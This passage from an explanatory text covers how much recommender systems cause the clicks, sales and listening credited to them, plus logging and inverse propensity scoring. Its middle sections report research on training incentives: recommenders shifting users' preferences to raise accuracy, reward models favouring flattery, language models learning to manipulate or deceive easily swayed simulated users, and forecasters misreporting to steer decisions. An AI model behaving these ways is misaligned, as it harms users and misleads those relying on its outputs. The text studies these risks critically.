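They also cite *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of Recommendations in the Mobile Internet* (Jannach and Hegelich, 2009), which studied a German site that sold games for mobile phones. Over four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned more than 155,000 customers to seven groups. Six groups saw lists ordered by different methods, some personalized and some not. The control group saw the site's usual lists, which its staff had ordered by hand, mostly by release date. The best personalized method raised sales of paid games by 3.6%. This is the effect of replacing one set of lists with another, so it doesn't measure how sales would change if customers saw no suggestions.

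The effects looked much larger on individual pages. On a page called "My Recommendations", a method based on other customers' behaviour produced over 50% more downloads than a list of best-sellers, counting free demos. Across the whole site, the same method raised paid sales by only 2% compared with the control group. One reason is that many customers bought games without seeing the personalized lists, for instance by going straight to the search page. The method with the highest total sales, which recommended games similar to those a customer already liked, did not significantly increase downloads on the "My Recommendations" page, so a company that judged the methods by that page alone might have chosen a different one.

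Counting only direct responses can also miss some of a recommender's effects. Jannach and Jugovac describe an online grocer whose recommender added 0.3% in direct revenue, while sales in one category rose by up to 26%, apparently because the recommendations introduced customers to it. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the rise.

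*Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand* (Kumar and Hosanagar, 2018) reports the closest experimental check on the Amazon result. For nine weeks in 2015, an American fashion retailer randomly hid the recommendations on its product pages during about 435,000 visits and showed them during about the same number. The recommendations were for similar products, such as other women's tops.

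When the recommendations were visible, every 100 views of a product were followed by 26.7 views of the products recommended with it. When the recommendations were hidden, there were still 17.6 such views, because visitors found the products through search or category pages, or already liked the designer. Spending on the recommended products was $56.50 per 100 views with the recommendations and $48.20 without them. So about two-thirds of the later views and 85% of the later spending would have happened anyway.

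Visible recommendations therefore added 9.1 views to the 17.6 that would have happened without them, or 34% of the 26.7 later views. If the additional views came from clicks on the recommendations, then recommendations caused at least 34% of the views from clicks, because visitors also reached the products in other ways. That is more than the 25% maximum for Amazon. The two sites sold different things, so both results could be right, but 25% is clearly not a general limit.

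Some of the additional sales also replaced others. Kumar and Hosanagar estimate that recommendations reduced sales of the product a visitor was already looking at by 1.9% per view and raised sales of the recommended alternatives by 9%. Since visitors also looked at more products, the combined sales of a product and its recommended alternatives rose by 11%. A system that credited the recommender with every purchase of a recommended product would greatly overstate the gain and miss the lost sales of the original product.

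### Spotify's attempt to avoid always-takers

Vlontzos and colleagues tried to remove unnecessary recommendations from Spotify's home screen. They had data from a holdback, so they could train a model to estimate both p₁ and p₀. A shared part of the model summarizes the features of the user and the content, and two separate outputs use that summary. One output learns from people who saw a recommendation and the other from people in the holdback.

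Spotify measured the two outcomes over different periods, which complicates subtracting p₀ from p₁ and recommending whatever has the largest effect. It used its short attribution window for people who saw a recommendation, but counted streams over two days for the holdback, because people take longer to find something by themselves.

Suppose a fan who is recommended an album has a 30% chance of playing it within an hour and a 50% chance of playing it within two days. Without the recommendation, the chance over two days is 40%. Comparing the two-day figures shows that the recommendation raises the chance by 10 percentage points. Comparing the one-hour figure with the recommendation to the two-day figure without it gives −10 points, which wrongly suggests that the recommendation discouraged the fan.

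The groups also differed in when their records began. The holdback records began when Spotify's servers would have sent a recommendation, while the others began when one appeared on a user's screen. Because of delays and differences in how the app displays content, the two counts differed by about 30%.

Measuring streams over the same two days in both groups would solve the problem of the windows, because random assignment already separates the recommendation's effect from organic listening. Vlontzos and colleagues instead avoid the subtraction. They use p₁ and p₀ separately and show a recommendation only if

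p₁ ≥ θ₁ and p₀ ≤ θ₀.

The first threshold, θ₁, requires a good chance that the user will play the content after seeing it. The second, θ₀, excludes users who are likely to find it anyway. Lowering θ₀ removes more recommendations.

This rule only roughly approximates choosing by effect. Suppose θ₁ is 30%, θ₀ is 50%, and, for simplicity, both probabilities cover the same period. The rule would reject a user whose chance of playing an album would rise from 60% to 90%, because 60% is above θ₀, but accept a user whose chance would rise from 31% to 32%.

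Spotify tested the rule for two weeks on millions of users. Two groups received recommendations from the new model, but Spotify applied the second threshold to only one. With that threshold, impressions (the number of times a recommendation appeared on a screen) fell by 7.1%. Time spent on recommended content changed by −0.37%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%. Spotify could therefore free up noticeable space on its home screen with little or no loss of listening.

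### Does it follow that 93% of impressions made a difference?

Vlontzos and colleagues infer from this result that about 93% of the original impressions were already incremental, meaning that the users would not have discovered the content without them. This doesn't follow, because harmlessly removing 7% of impressions is evidence about those impressions and doesn't show that each of the others made a difference.

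Suppose a recommender produces 1,000 impressions and 120 clicks. Of the users who clicked, 90 would have reached the item anyway and 30 would not. The operator identifies 70 of the 90 and stops showing them the recommendation. They all reach the item by another route, so total visits stay the same. Of the remaining 930 impressions, only 30 are incremental, while 20 went to people who would have come anyway and 880 went to people who didn't click. By the reasoning in the Spotify paper, all 930 would be incremental.

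The 7% figure was also partly Spotify's choice. Vlontzos and colleagues set the thresholds to meet targets for reducing impressions while limiting any loss of listening. If they had aimed for a 3% reduction and achieved it without harm, 97% of impressions would have counted as incremental by the same argument.

How well the rule selected impressions to remove also depends on how much of the listening to recommended content was caused by impressions, which the test didn't measure. If impressions caused only 10% of it, removing 7.1% of them at random would lower that listening by about 0.7%. This is inside the confidence interval, so the rule might have done no better than random removal. If impressions caused most of the listening, random removal would have lowered it by several percent, and the rule did much better. Vlontzos and colleagues expect the second case because users who don't follow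 an artist have few other reliable ways to discover new work on Spotify. That is plausible, but a direct test would compare total listening with and without recommendations over the same period.

They also found that training on the holdback improved the calibration of p₁, especially for users with high predicted probabilities. They take this as evidence that the model had learned something more general about how people respond to recommendations. It might have, but the holdback also gave the model more data. In either case, we can't infer the number of always-takers from good calibration of p₁.

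### Shares of different things

The 25% from Amazon is a share of clicks, while the 93% from Spotify is a share of impressions, most of which may lead to nothing. The two figures therefore don't show that Spotify's recommendations are almost four times as effective. In the example with 1,000 impressions, the recommender caused 30 visits, which is 25% of the clicks but only 3% of the impressions.

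| Study | Share of what? | Estimated share that recommendations caused |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Clicks on Amazon's "also bought" recommendations | At most 25% |
| Sharma and colleagues | All product page views on Amazon | About 8% |
| Kumar and Hosanagar | Later views of recommended products | About 34% |
| Kumar and Hosanagar | Later spending on recommended products | About 15% |
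| Vlontzos and colleagues | Impressions on Spotify's home screen | 93%, by a doubtful inference |

The two rows for the fashion retailer show that the answer depends on the denominator, even within one study. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, also reports a figure of 93%, but that is the share of a difference in viewing that comes from matching recommendations to the right users.

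### Paying for customers who were already coming

Advertisers make the same mistake when they credit an advertisement with every purchase that follows a click. People who click on search advertisements often already intend to buy. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) describe a series of large field experiments on eBay's paid search advertisements. They found that the true returns were only a fraction of non-experimental estimates.

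The most extreme case was advertising on searches for eBay's own brand name. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably trying to get to eBay. If an advertisement appears above the ordinary link, they may click it instead, and eBay pays for a visit it would have had for free. The experiments found no measurable short-term benefit from these advertisements, though the advertisements might have had a slower effect.

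Suppose a company pays $1,000 for 1,000 clicks on its advertisements, and 100 of those visitors buy something, with an average profit of $20 before the cost of the advertising. The usual count credits the advertisements with all 100 purchases, for earnings of $2,000, twice what they cost. If 90 of the buyers would have bought anyway, the advertisements earned only $200, and the company lost $800.

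## When training rewards a system for influencing what it predicts

Suppose a video site's recommender leads Ana to like comedies more, which makes her clicks easier to predict. The change in her taste could be a by-product of showing her videos she seemed to like. Or training might have selected for it, if versions that narrowed people's tastes scored better. Or the recommender might contain a model of how viewers respond and use it to choose videos that will make Ana more predictable.

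The site's log could look the same in all three cases, but the evidence for them is very different. Influence as a by-product is well documented, for instance by the sleep reminders that changed people's viewing for weeks. Evidence that training can select for influence comes mostly from small simulations. The idea that a system might plan its influence to predict better is still largely theoretical.

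### Incentives that training can hide

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when training leads a system to improve its score by changing its own data. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in the data caused by a system's own behaviour.

A recommender can cause such a shift by changing what its users like or which people use it. Suppose it correctly predicts 90% of the clicks of 50 predictable users and 50% of the clicks of 50 erratic ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If half of the erratic users leave the site, its accuracy rises to about 77%, even though it predicts nobody's clicks any better.

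Such a shift can be welcome, as when a school's forecasts lead to extra help for students. It is a problem when it raises the system's score in a way the designers didn't intend.

Krueger and his co-authors distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would teach the system that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. On the site above, the incentive to drive away erratic users is present, but it may stay hidden if training checks only whether each prediction matches the next click. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which videos make people leave.

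Developers often hide incentives from models. For example, a model would score better on a test if it memorized the answers, so developers keep the test data out of training. Similarly, a developer could try to hide the incentive to change users' preferences. Rewarding a system for keeping preferences fixed is different, because it would also discourage changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

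### A wrong prediction that pays off later

When a system doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether the incentive is hidden or the system failed to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner (the model in training) should pursue any incentive that training reveals.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts a value above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

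Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 for both has an average total error of 2. If it instead always predicts 0.51 for the second number, its error on that number rises by about 0.26, but this worse prediction makes the first number easier to predict later. Its error on the first number falls to zero, so its average total error is 1.26.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts the predictions in small steps to reduce the current error, without accounting for their effect on the next step. Moving the second prediction away from zero always increases the current error, so that prediction settles near zero.

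The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, each with its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of the best-scoring 20% and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction happens to be above 0.5 has an easier first target, so this selection favours it. Gradient descent still pushes the prediction towards zero, but selection can outweigh it. Large populations often failed the test, and more frequent selection made failure more likely.

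In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages zero points per step, and one that always defects averages minus a half. The researchers set the learners to maximize only their current reward, so they were meant to defect. Ordinary training almost always produced defection, but population-based training often produced cooperation.

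Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, could fail this test without any selection between learners. Because it usually repeats its last action, most of its records of cooperation come just after earlier cooperation, when rewards are higher. It then credits the current action with a benefit that the previous action produced. This resembles crediting a recommendation with a purchase by someone who already wanted the item. Q-learning failed in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers chose starting conditions that favoured failure. With ordinary starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

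Krueger and his co-authors proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. With swapping, a learner that predicts 0.51 makes the next task easier for whichever learner arrives after it, and gains no advantage over that learner. In both tests, swapping usually reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. One exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

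Companies do something similar to population-based training when they run several versions of a recommender on different groups of users and keep the version with the best results. If each group stays with one version for months, a version that makes its users more predictable will have an advantage. The unit tests suggest that this kind of selection could reveal the incentive, but they don't show that this has happened at any company.

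### A simulated news site

The same researchers simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time a recommender put an article at the top of the page, the type of user who saw it became more interested in its topic. Users also became more likely to return if they liked the top article. Each recommender learned to predict which article a user would click, and population-based training selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy.

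Over 20 trials, selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

A recommender that learns faster might change its users faster even without an incentive to change them. The researchers therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused larger shifts than the others, and at low accuracy they caused smaller ones. This fits the idea that only fairly good recommenders could exploit the incentive. But the comparison can't fully separate learning from influence, because shifting the users also raises accuracy.

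Context swapping didn't help here. Each copy of the site develops a different audience, so a recommender that moves between copies keeps getting users it hasn't learned to predict. Swapping had no clear effect on the shifts with population-based training, and mainly slowed learning without it.

The simulation guarantees that recommendations change people, so it can test only whether selection increases the change. Whether it did depended on the settings. Selection increased the change when the site began with a roughly even mix of users, and when that mix changed faster than the users' interests did.

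### Putting the influence into the training objective

Gradient descent passed the unit tests because its calculation treated the next target as fixed. If a developer instead includes the system's effect on the target in the calculation, gradient descent will use that effect.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) rewarded such influence on purpose in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They wanted to forecast an AI model's worst failures across a very large number of inputs after testing it on far fewer. An existing method gives each test input a risk score, fits a line to the highest scores and extends the line to rarer inputs. On a set of toxic prompts from real users, the method's forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tried.

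Researchers trained the models so that their failures followed the forecast line more closely, rather than improving the forecaster. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 by changing the model's behaviour.

A model could also become more predictable by failing more often. To discourage this, the researchers let training adjust an input's risk score only when the change would lower it. This kind of safeguard is easier to design when everyone agrees which direction is better, as they do about leaked passwords. A news site would find it much harder to say which changes in its readers' interests are improvements.

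### Changing preferences and winning approval

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase a reward, and it can count rewards that arrive long after an action. A recommender trained this way to maximize clicks over a month may therefore receive more reward by changing what people like, if the new tastes are easier to satisfy.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on past interactions to predict these changes under different recommenders, and compared each prediction with a "safe" change, such as the one that would occur without the recommender's interference. In experiments with simulated users, recommenders penalized for departing from the safe change could avoid manipulative behaviour and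 still get users to engage. The method depends on a good estimate of how people would change on their own, which is a counterfactual outcome.

Training language models on people's ratings creates a related incentive. A developer typically fits a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A chatbot can get a high rating by being right, but also by agreeing with what the user already believes.

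*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured this tendency in five reward models on four sets of questions. The researchers checked how often a model that would otherwise have favoured the correct answer switched to a different one when a user suggested it. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%. An attempt to remove the bias cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16% on one set of questions, but raised a different model's rate from 76% to 89% on another.

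These figures show that a flattering answer can earn more reward than a correct one, but not what a chatbot trained on those rewards would do or whether it would change anyone's mind. Agreeing with users can earn a good rating without changing their preferences.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other rewards that had kept flattery in check. The update included several changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

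In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by training language models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate or deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest normally. This is good evidence that training on ratings can select for influence, though language models played the users, and real people may respond differently.

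### Forecasts conditional on what people do

When its forecasts affect the outcome, as the newspaper's flour forecasts did, a forecaster trained with a proper scoring rule can have the same kind of incentive.

One response is to make the forecast conditional on what people do about it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows why with a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and suppose an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. Every forecast that is not conditional on distancing is then wrong, because a forecast above 50% leads to distancing and no outbreak, and any other forecast leads to no distancing and an outbreak.

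The forecaster could instead publish two forecasts, a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it. If officials respond by imposing distancing, both forecasts are still correct. Climate scientists similarly make separate temperature forecasts for different levels of future emissions.

Making a forecast conditional on an action works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that action. Suppose a forecaster predicts the chance of an outbreak with and without official distancing, and an alarming forecast leads many people to stay at home before officials decide anything. The chance of an outbreak without official distancing then depends on what the forecaster publishes. The forecaster could also make the forecasts conditional on how many people stay at home, but someone has to identify and measure every important response.

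Hidden causes can also spoil a conditional forecast. Suppose officials see hospital reports that the forecaster doesn't. If they impose distancing after a reassuring forecast, the reports were probably bad, whereas if they impose it after an alarming one, the reports may have been ordinary. The chance of an outbreak given distancing then depends on which forecast was issued, even though the forecast affects the disease only through distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, we can guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome, meaning that once we know the action, the forecast gives no further information about the outcome.

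Another option is to forecast only a short time ahead, so that policy has no time to change the result. That avoids the problem but gives officials less warning.

### Making forecasters compete

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster may score better by lying. Suppose a company must choose between plan A, which has a 50% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 25% chance. The company asks a forecaster how likely each plan is to succeed and picks the one with the higher forecast. It then scores the forecast for the chosen plan by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so scores closer to zero are better.

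If the forecaster honestly reports that A has a 50% chance of success and B has a 25% chance, the company chooses A, and the forecaster's expected score is −0.693. If the forecaster instead reports a 20% chance for A, the company chooses B. The expected score improves to −0.562, because the forecast for B is honest and B's outcome is easier to predict than A's. The company never tries A, so it won't find out that the forecast for A was false. Hudson (2024) uses these probabilities in *Joint Scoring Rules* to explain an older theorem by Othman and Sandholm. If a decision-maker always picks the plan that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead them to the plan they would actually prefer.

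Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so that the rewards sum to zero. The company takes the most favourable forecast it receives for each plan, then chooses the plan with the best of these forecasts. The table shows what happens with two forecasters who are both honest about B.

| What they say about plan A | Plan chosen | First forecaster's own score | Second forecaster's own score | Reward to the second |
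|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | −0.916 | −0.693 | +0.223 |
| Both say 20% | B | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |

Moving the company to the more predictable plan improves both forecasters' own scores equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other. If both lie about A, either can gain 0.223 by switching to the honest forecast. If one exaggerates B's prospects enough that the company chooses B, the other can gain by being honest about B. In every equilibrium (where neither forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts), the company chooses A and both forecasters report A's chances honestly.

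The main results assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Competition removes their incentive to lie but doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Two copies of one language model, trained on the same data, might both mistakenly estimate that A has a 20% chance. The company would then choose B, and there would be no result from A to correct the estimate.

Forecasters also have little incentive to be honest about plans the company doesn't choose. A forecaster loses nothing by telling the truth about B, but it often loses nothing by being somewhat wrong either. A company that wants to know why B is worse, or that may need B later, can't fully rely on those forecasts. Using the most favourable forecast is also difficult in practice, because the company has to ignore a warning whenever the forecasters disagree. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters,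 but with three or more it can fail unless the forecasters can coordinate or the company sometimes chooses at random.

In a toy experiment, models trained with these rewards didn't learn to influence the decision, even when the environment made doing so advantageous. The same training also stopped models that had already learned to influence the decision from doing so, and it worked faster than removing the original incentive alone.

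Boeken and colleagues describe a different repair for unconditional forecasts, which scores only how far the forecast is from the probability it produces. In the flour example, it keeps the (p − θ)² part of the error and drops the part that rewards predictable shortages. If y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes from two weeks with the same forecast, the product (y₁ − θ)(y₂ − θ) averages exactly (p − θ)². The newspaper would then do best by publishing 0.6. But this estimate needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, so it can't score a forecast of a single election.

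### Language models trained on questions with known answers

Developers now use proper scoring rules to train language models to forecast real events. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other news. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cut-off date, wrote out its reasoning and gave a probability. A separate language model had already determined the outcomes from later news. Training then made the reasoning behind better-scoring forecasts more likely.

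They tested the trained model on 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (always answering 50% gives 0.25), and the average calibration error fell from about 22 percentage points to 10. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trained the search for evidence. It used *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which replays events from the betting site Polymarket together with dated news articles. The model searched for articles, read them and made new forecasts at several dates before each event was settled. On later events, the outcome it rated most likely was correct for 50.5% of questions, up from 41.6%.

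Ye and colleagues also found that a proper scoring rule can fail even when forecasts don't influence the outcome, because of how training uses the scores. A common method samples several forecasts of the same event, subtracts the average score from each score, and divides the results by the spread of the scores. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the sampled forecasts are all near 80%. Their squared errors are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen as when it does. Dividing by the spread therefore makes training respond less to the cases where the event doesn't happen, which pushes the forecasts towards roughly 94%. Ye and colleagues skipped this division, and their experiments confirmed that including it made the forecasts worse.

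### Why past questions protect the training

Training on past events gives a model no reward for influencing them. The winner of a November 2024 election stays the same whatever probability a model assigns in 2026. When training compares several forecasts, it scores them all against the same fixed result, so none can score better by changing it. Turtel and colleagues also hid the forecasts from the model that established the outcomes, so a forecast couldn't influence its own score that way.

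This protection covers only the trained model's own influence. Earlier forecasts may still have influenced the events, as when a poll discourages a candidate's supporters, and a model can learn that pattern. The protection also ends once the model is released. Turtel and colleagues say they did not evaluate feedback loops during deployment.

Some systems already learn by forecasting events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) generates questions about upcoming events, records a model's forecasts and reasoning, and supplies the reward once the outcome is known. This alone doesn't create an incentive to influence the outcomes. If nobody reads the forecasts, they can't affect what happens any more than they could affect past events.

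Even if people act on the forecasts, whether training rewards influence depends on which forecasts it compares. Suppose the newspaper prints a 0.6 probability of a flour shortage, and its developer scores several unpublished alternatives against the same weeks. A forecast of 1.0 scores badly because shoppers never saw it, so it could not cause shortages. Now suppose the newspaper prints different forecasts in different towns, and the developer scores each one against its own town's shortages. A forecast of 1.0 then beats 0.6 because shoppers' reactions help make it come true. Both designs use the same scoring rule, but only the second rewards the model for causing shortages.

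We don't yet know how much this matters for real forecasting systems. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the field's challenges. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that published forecasts can influence markets, but that existing evaluations have not established that forecasts from these systems do.

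A model might also learn to influence outcomes without being rewarded for it. Hudson suggests that a model trained only on past events could later be used where it can detect that its forecasts affect outcomes. If it had learned something like "choose the forecast that will score best", it might then choose a forecast for its effects. But it might equally have learned only to estimate probabilities from evidence. Training on past events can't distinguish the two, because both produce the same forecasts when forecasts can't affect the outcome. This is the third case from the start of the section, and it remains a conjecture for real forecasting models.

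A developer could keep most of the protection during live training by rewarding only forecasts that nobody sees until the event is over. The model would still learn from recent events, including ones that its published forecasts had affected, but the rewarded forecasts could not have caused their own success. The developer would have to know which forecasts people saw, and when.

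## Recording where each outcome came from

Facts such as who saw a forecast and when are easy to save when a system acts, but often impossible to recover later. No standard prescribes the record below, but each field holds information that a later analysis may need. The last column shows an invented record of Ana's visit to a film site.

| Field | Question it answers | Ana's record |
|---|---|---|
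| Candidates considered | What else could the system have shown? | Films A and B |
| Item shown | What did it choose? | Film A |
| Position | How prominent was it? | First on the home page |
| Model version | Which model chose it? | Version 12, trained on data up to 30 June |
| Propensity | How likely was this choice? | 0.9, given that the site recommended something |
| Action withheld | Did the site deliberately show nothing? | No (it does so on a random 5% of visits) |
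| What the person saw | Did the item reach her, and in what form? | On screen for four seconds from 8:02, captioned "Popular this week" |
| Later outcome | What happened, and when? | Clicked at 8:03 and watched for 70 minutes |
| Linking rule | Why does this outcome belong to this exposure? | First click on the film within 24 hours of exposure |
| Training label | Did a later model learn from the outcome? | Yes, as "clicked" in the training data for version 13 |

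This record can't show whether Ana would have watched the film anyway. It becomes useful when combined with many others, including records of people who saw film B or nothing.

### What the fields are for

An analyst needs the list of candidates to define Y(0), because it shows what Ana might have seen instead of film A. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, a 2024 paper, describes a fuller record called counterfactual logging. When a user opens the site, the operator records what the current model chose and what several other models would have shown the same user at that moment.

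The alternative is counterfactual reconstruction, in which the operator saves the inputs and runs other models on them later. This allows the operator to evaluate a model that didn't exist at the time of the visit. But models change with retraining and films leave the catalogue, so recreating an old visit can be hard. The operator can check the method by reconstructing the choices of the model that was in use. If the reconstruction puts film B first where the log has film A, the operator shouldn't trust it for other models either. Neither method shows how Ana would have responded to a film she never saw.

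Position matters because people pay less attention to items lower in a list. Suppose only 20% of users look at the tenth film, and a film in that position gets 6 clicks from 100 lists. About 20 people looked at it, so its click rate among them was 30%, not 6%. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) explains that an analyst can often estimate the effect of position from old logs. Correcting for all of the ranking's effects also requires knowing how likely the system was to include the film in the list.

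The site's servers may send a recommendation that never appears on Ana's screen, so the record needs to show what she saw. In a hospital, this field would hold the score as the doctor saw it and the time the doctor opened it. If the doctor prescribed a drug at 9:10 and opened the score at 9:15, the score can't have caused the prescription.

The operator needs to create a record even when the system withholds a recommendation, because otherwise nobody can count the people who reached the film without one. Unlike Spotify's records, these should also begin at the same event whether or not the system makes a recommendation.

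An operator who saves only "attributed: yes" can't later apply a different attribution window. An analyst who has the time of the outcome and the linking rule can recalculate the credit under any window the data cover. The record also has to distinguish "no click within 24 hours" from "24 hours have not yet passed", since a model trained before the window closes would learn to treat slow responders as uninterested.

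The last field lets the operator find outcomes that an earlier model helped produce. If film A's prominent position turns out to have caused many of its clicks, the developer of version 13 can correct for that position or leave those clicks out.

### Inverse propensity scoring

Suppose the site recommends either film A or film B on each of 1,000 visits, choosing A with probability 0.9. It shows A 900 times and gets 270 clicks, and shows B 100 times and gets 40. Film A gets almost seven times as many clicks as B, but it was also shown nine times as often.

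Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates how many clicks each film would have received if the site had shown it on every visit. It divides each click by the propensity of the choice that led to it. A click on A counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 clicks, and a click on B counts as 1/0.1, or 10. This gives 270/0.9 = 300 clicks for A and 40/0.1 = 400 for B, or rates of 30% and 40% over the 1,000 visits.

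In this case, we could get the same rates by dividing each film's clicks by the number of times the site showed it. We need propensities when the site's choice depends on the visitor. Suppose 500 of the visitors are keen and 500 are lukewarm, and the site usually shows A to the keen ones and B to the lukewarm ones.

| Visitors | Film | Propensity | Times shown | Clicks | Click rate | Clicks ÷ propensity |
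|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | A | 0.9 | 450 | 270 | 60% | 300 |
| Keen | B | 0.1 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 350 |
| Lukewarm | A | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 50 |
| Lukewarm | B | 0.9 | 450 | 90 | 20% | 100 |

Dividing clicks by times shown gives a rate of 55% (275/500) for A and 25% (125/500) for B. But B does better with both kinds of visitor. A looks better only because the site showed it mostly to people who click a lot, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. IPS estimates 350 clicks for A and 450 for B, or rates of 35% and 45%, which are the correct averages over all the visitors.

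IPS works because it makes every visit count once on average. If the site has a 10% chance of showing B to a visitor, her response to B has a 10% chance of entering the log and counts ten times when it does.

The same records can also be used to evaluate a policy that nobody has tried. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Suppose the site is considering showing B to keen visitors and A to lukewarm ones. The analyst keeps only the visits where the site's choice matched this policy, which are 50 keen visits with 35 clicks and 50 lukewarm visits with 5. Dividing the clicks by the propensities gives 35/0.1 + 5/0.1 = 400 clicks per 1,000 visits, or 40%. The new policy would do worse than showing B to everyone.

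These rates are for visitors who were shown a film, so they don't measure how many clicks the recommendation caused. To measure that, the site must include showing nothing as an option, with its own propensity. Suppose the site shows nothing on 5% of another 1,000 visits, and 12 of those 50 visitors find film B by themselves. Dividing 12 by 0.05 gives an estimate of 240 visitors out of 1,000, or an organic rate of 24%. If 40% of visitors reach B when the site recommends it, the recommendation adds about 16 percentage points.

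### Where the propensities come from

IPS requires the true probabilities, which are easiest to know if you set them yourself. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) considers a platform that chooses one item at a time for a prominent place on its home page. Because the platform randomizes its choice using only recorded information about the visit, it can't have chosen an item for a hidden reason that also affects the response.

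The method also assumes that a user's response depends only on what the platform shows on that visit. The paper calls this assumption reasonable for a home page, but it would fail for effects like those of the sleep reminders, which changed viewing for weeks.

Some systems choose at random without calculating the propensity. In Thompson sampling, a popular method for recommenders, the system draws a plausible click rate for each item from a distribution based on what it has learned, and shows the item with the highest draw. Suppose film A's draw can be anywhere from 20% to 40% and film B's anywhere from 30% to 50%, with all values equally likely. A can win only if both draws fall between 30% and 40%, which happens a quarter of the time, and A then wins half the time. A's propensity is therefore 12.5%, but the system never calculates it.

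The calculation is harder with many items and less convenient distributions, but *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (2025) derives a general formula for it. For each value that A might draw, the formula multiplies the probability of that value by the probability that every other item draws a lower value, then adds up the results. According to the paper, practitioners without such a method had to use data from a system that chose every item with equal probability.

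If nobody saved or set the propensities, an analyst can try to estimate them from the log. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) warns that such estimates are noisy and skewed without randomized data, which most public recommendation datasets lack. The paper proposes grouping responses with similar estimated propensities, which is less sensitive to errors in the individual estimates. But if the site chose film A for reasons missing from the log, this grouping may not remove the bias.

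### When propensities are small or zero

Chance can make IPS inaccurate even with the right propensities. Suppose the site is set to show B on 10% of 1,000 visits but happens to show it 120 times, and gets 48 clicks. Plain IPS estimates that showing B on every visit would get 48/0.1 = 480 clicks, or 48%, although only 40% of the people who saw B clicked.

The self-normalized version corrects for this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of visits:

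SNIPS = Σ (rⱼ mⱼ / pⱼ) / Σ (mⱼ / pⱼ).

Here rⱼ is the outcome of visit j, pⱼ is the propensity of the choice the site made, and mⱼ is 1 if that choice matches the policy the analyst is evaluating and 0 otherwise. In the example, the total weight is 120/0.1 = 1,200, so the estimate is 480/1,200, or 40%. Self-normalizing adds a small bias, which shrinks as visits increase, but it usually makes the estimate much steadier.

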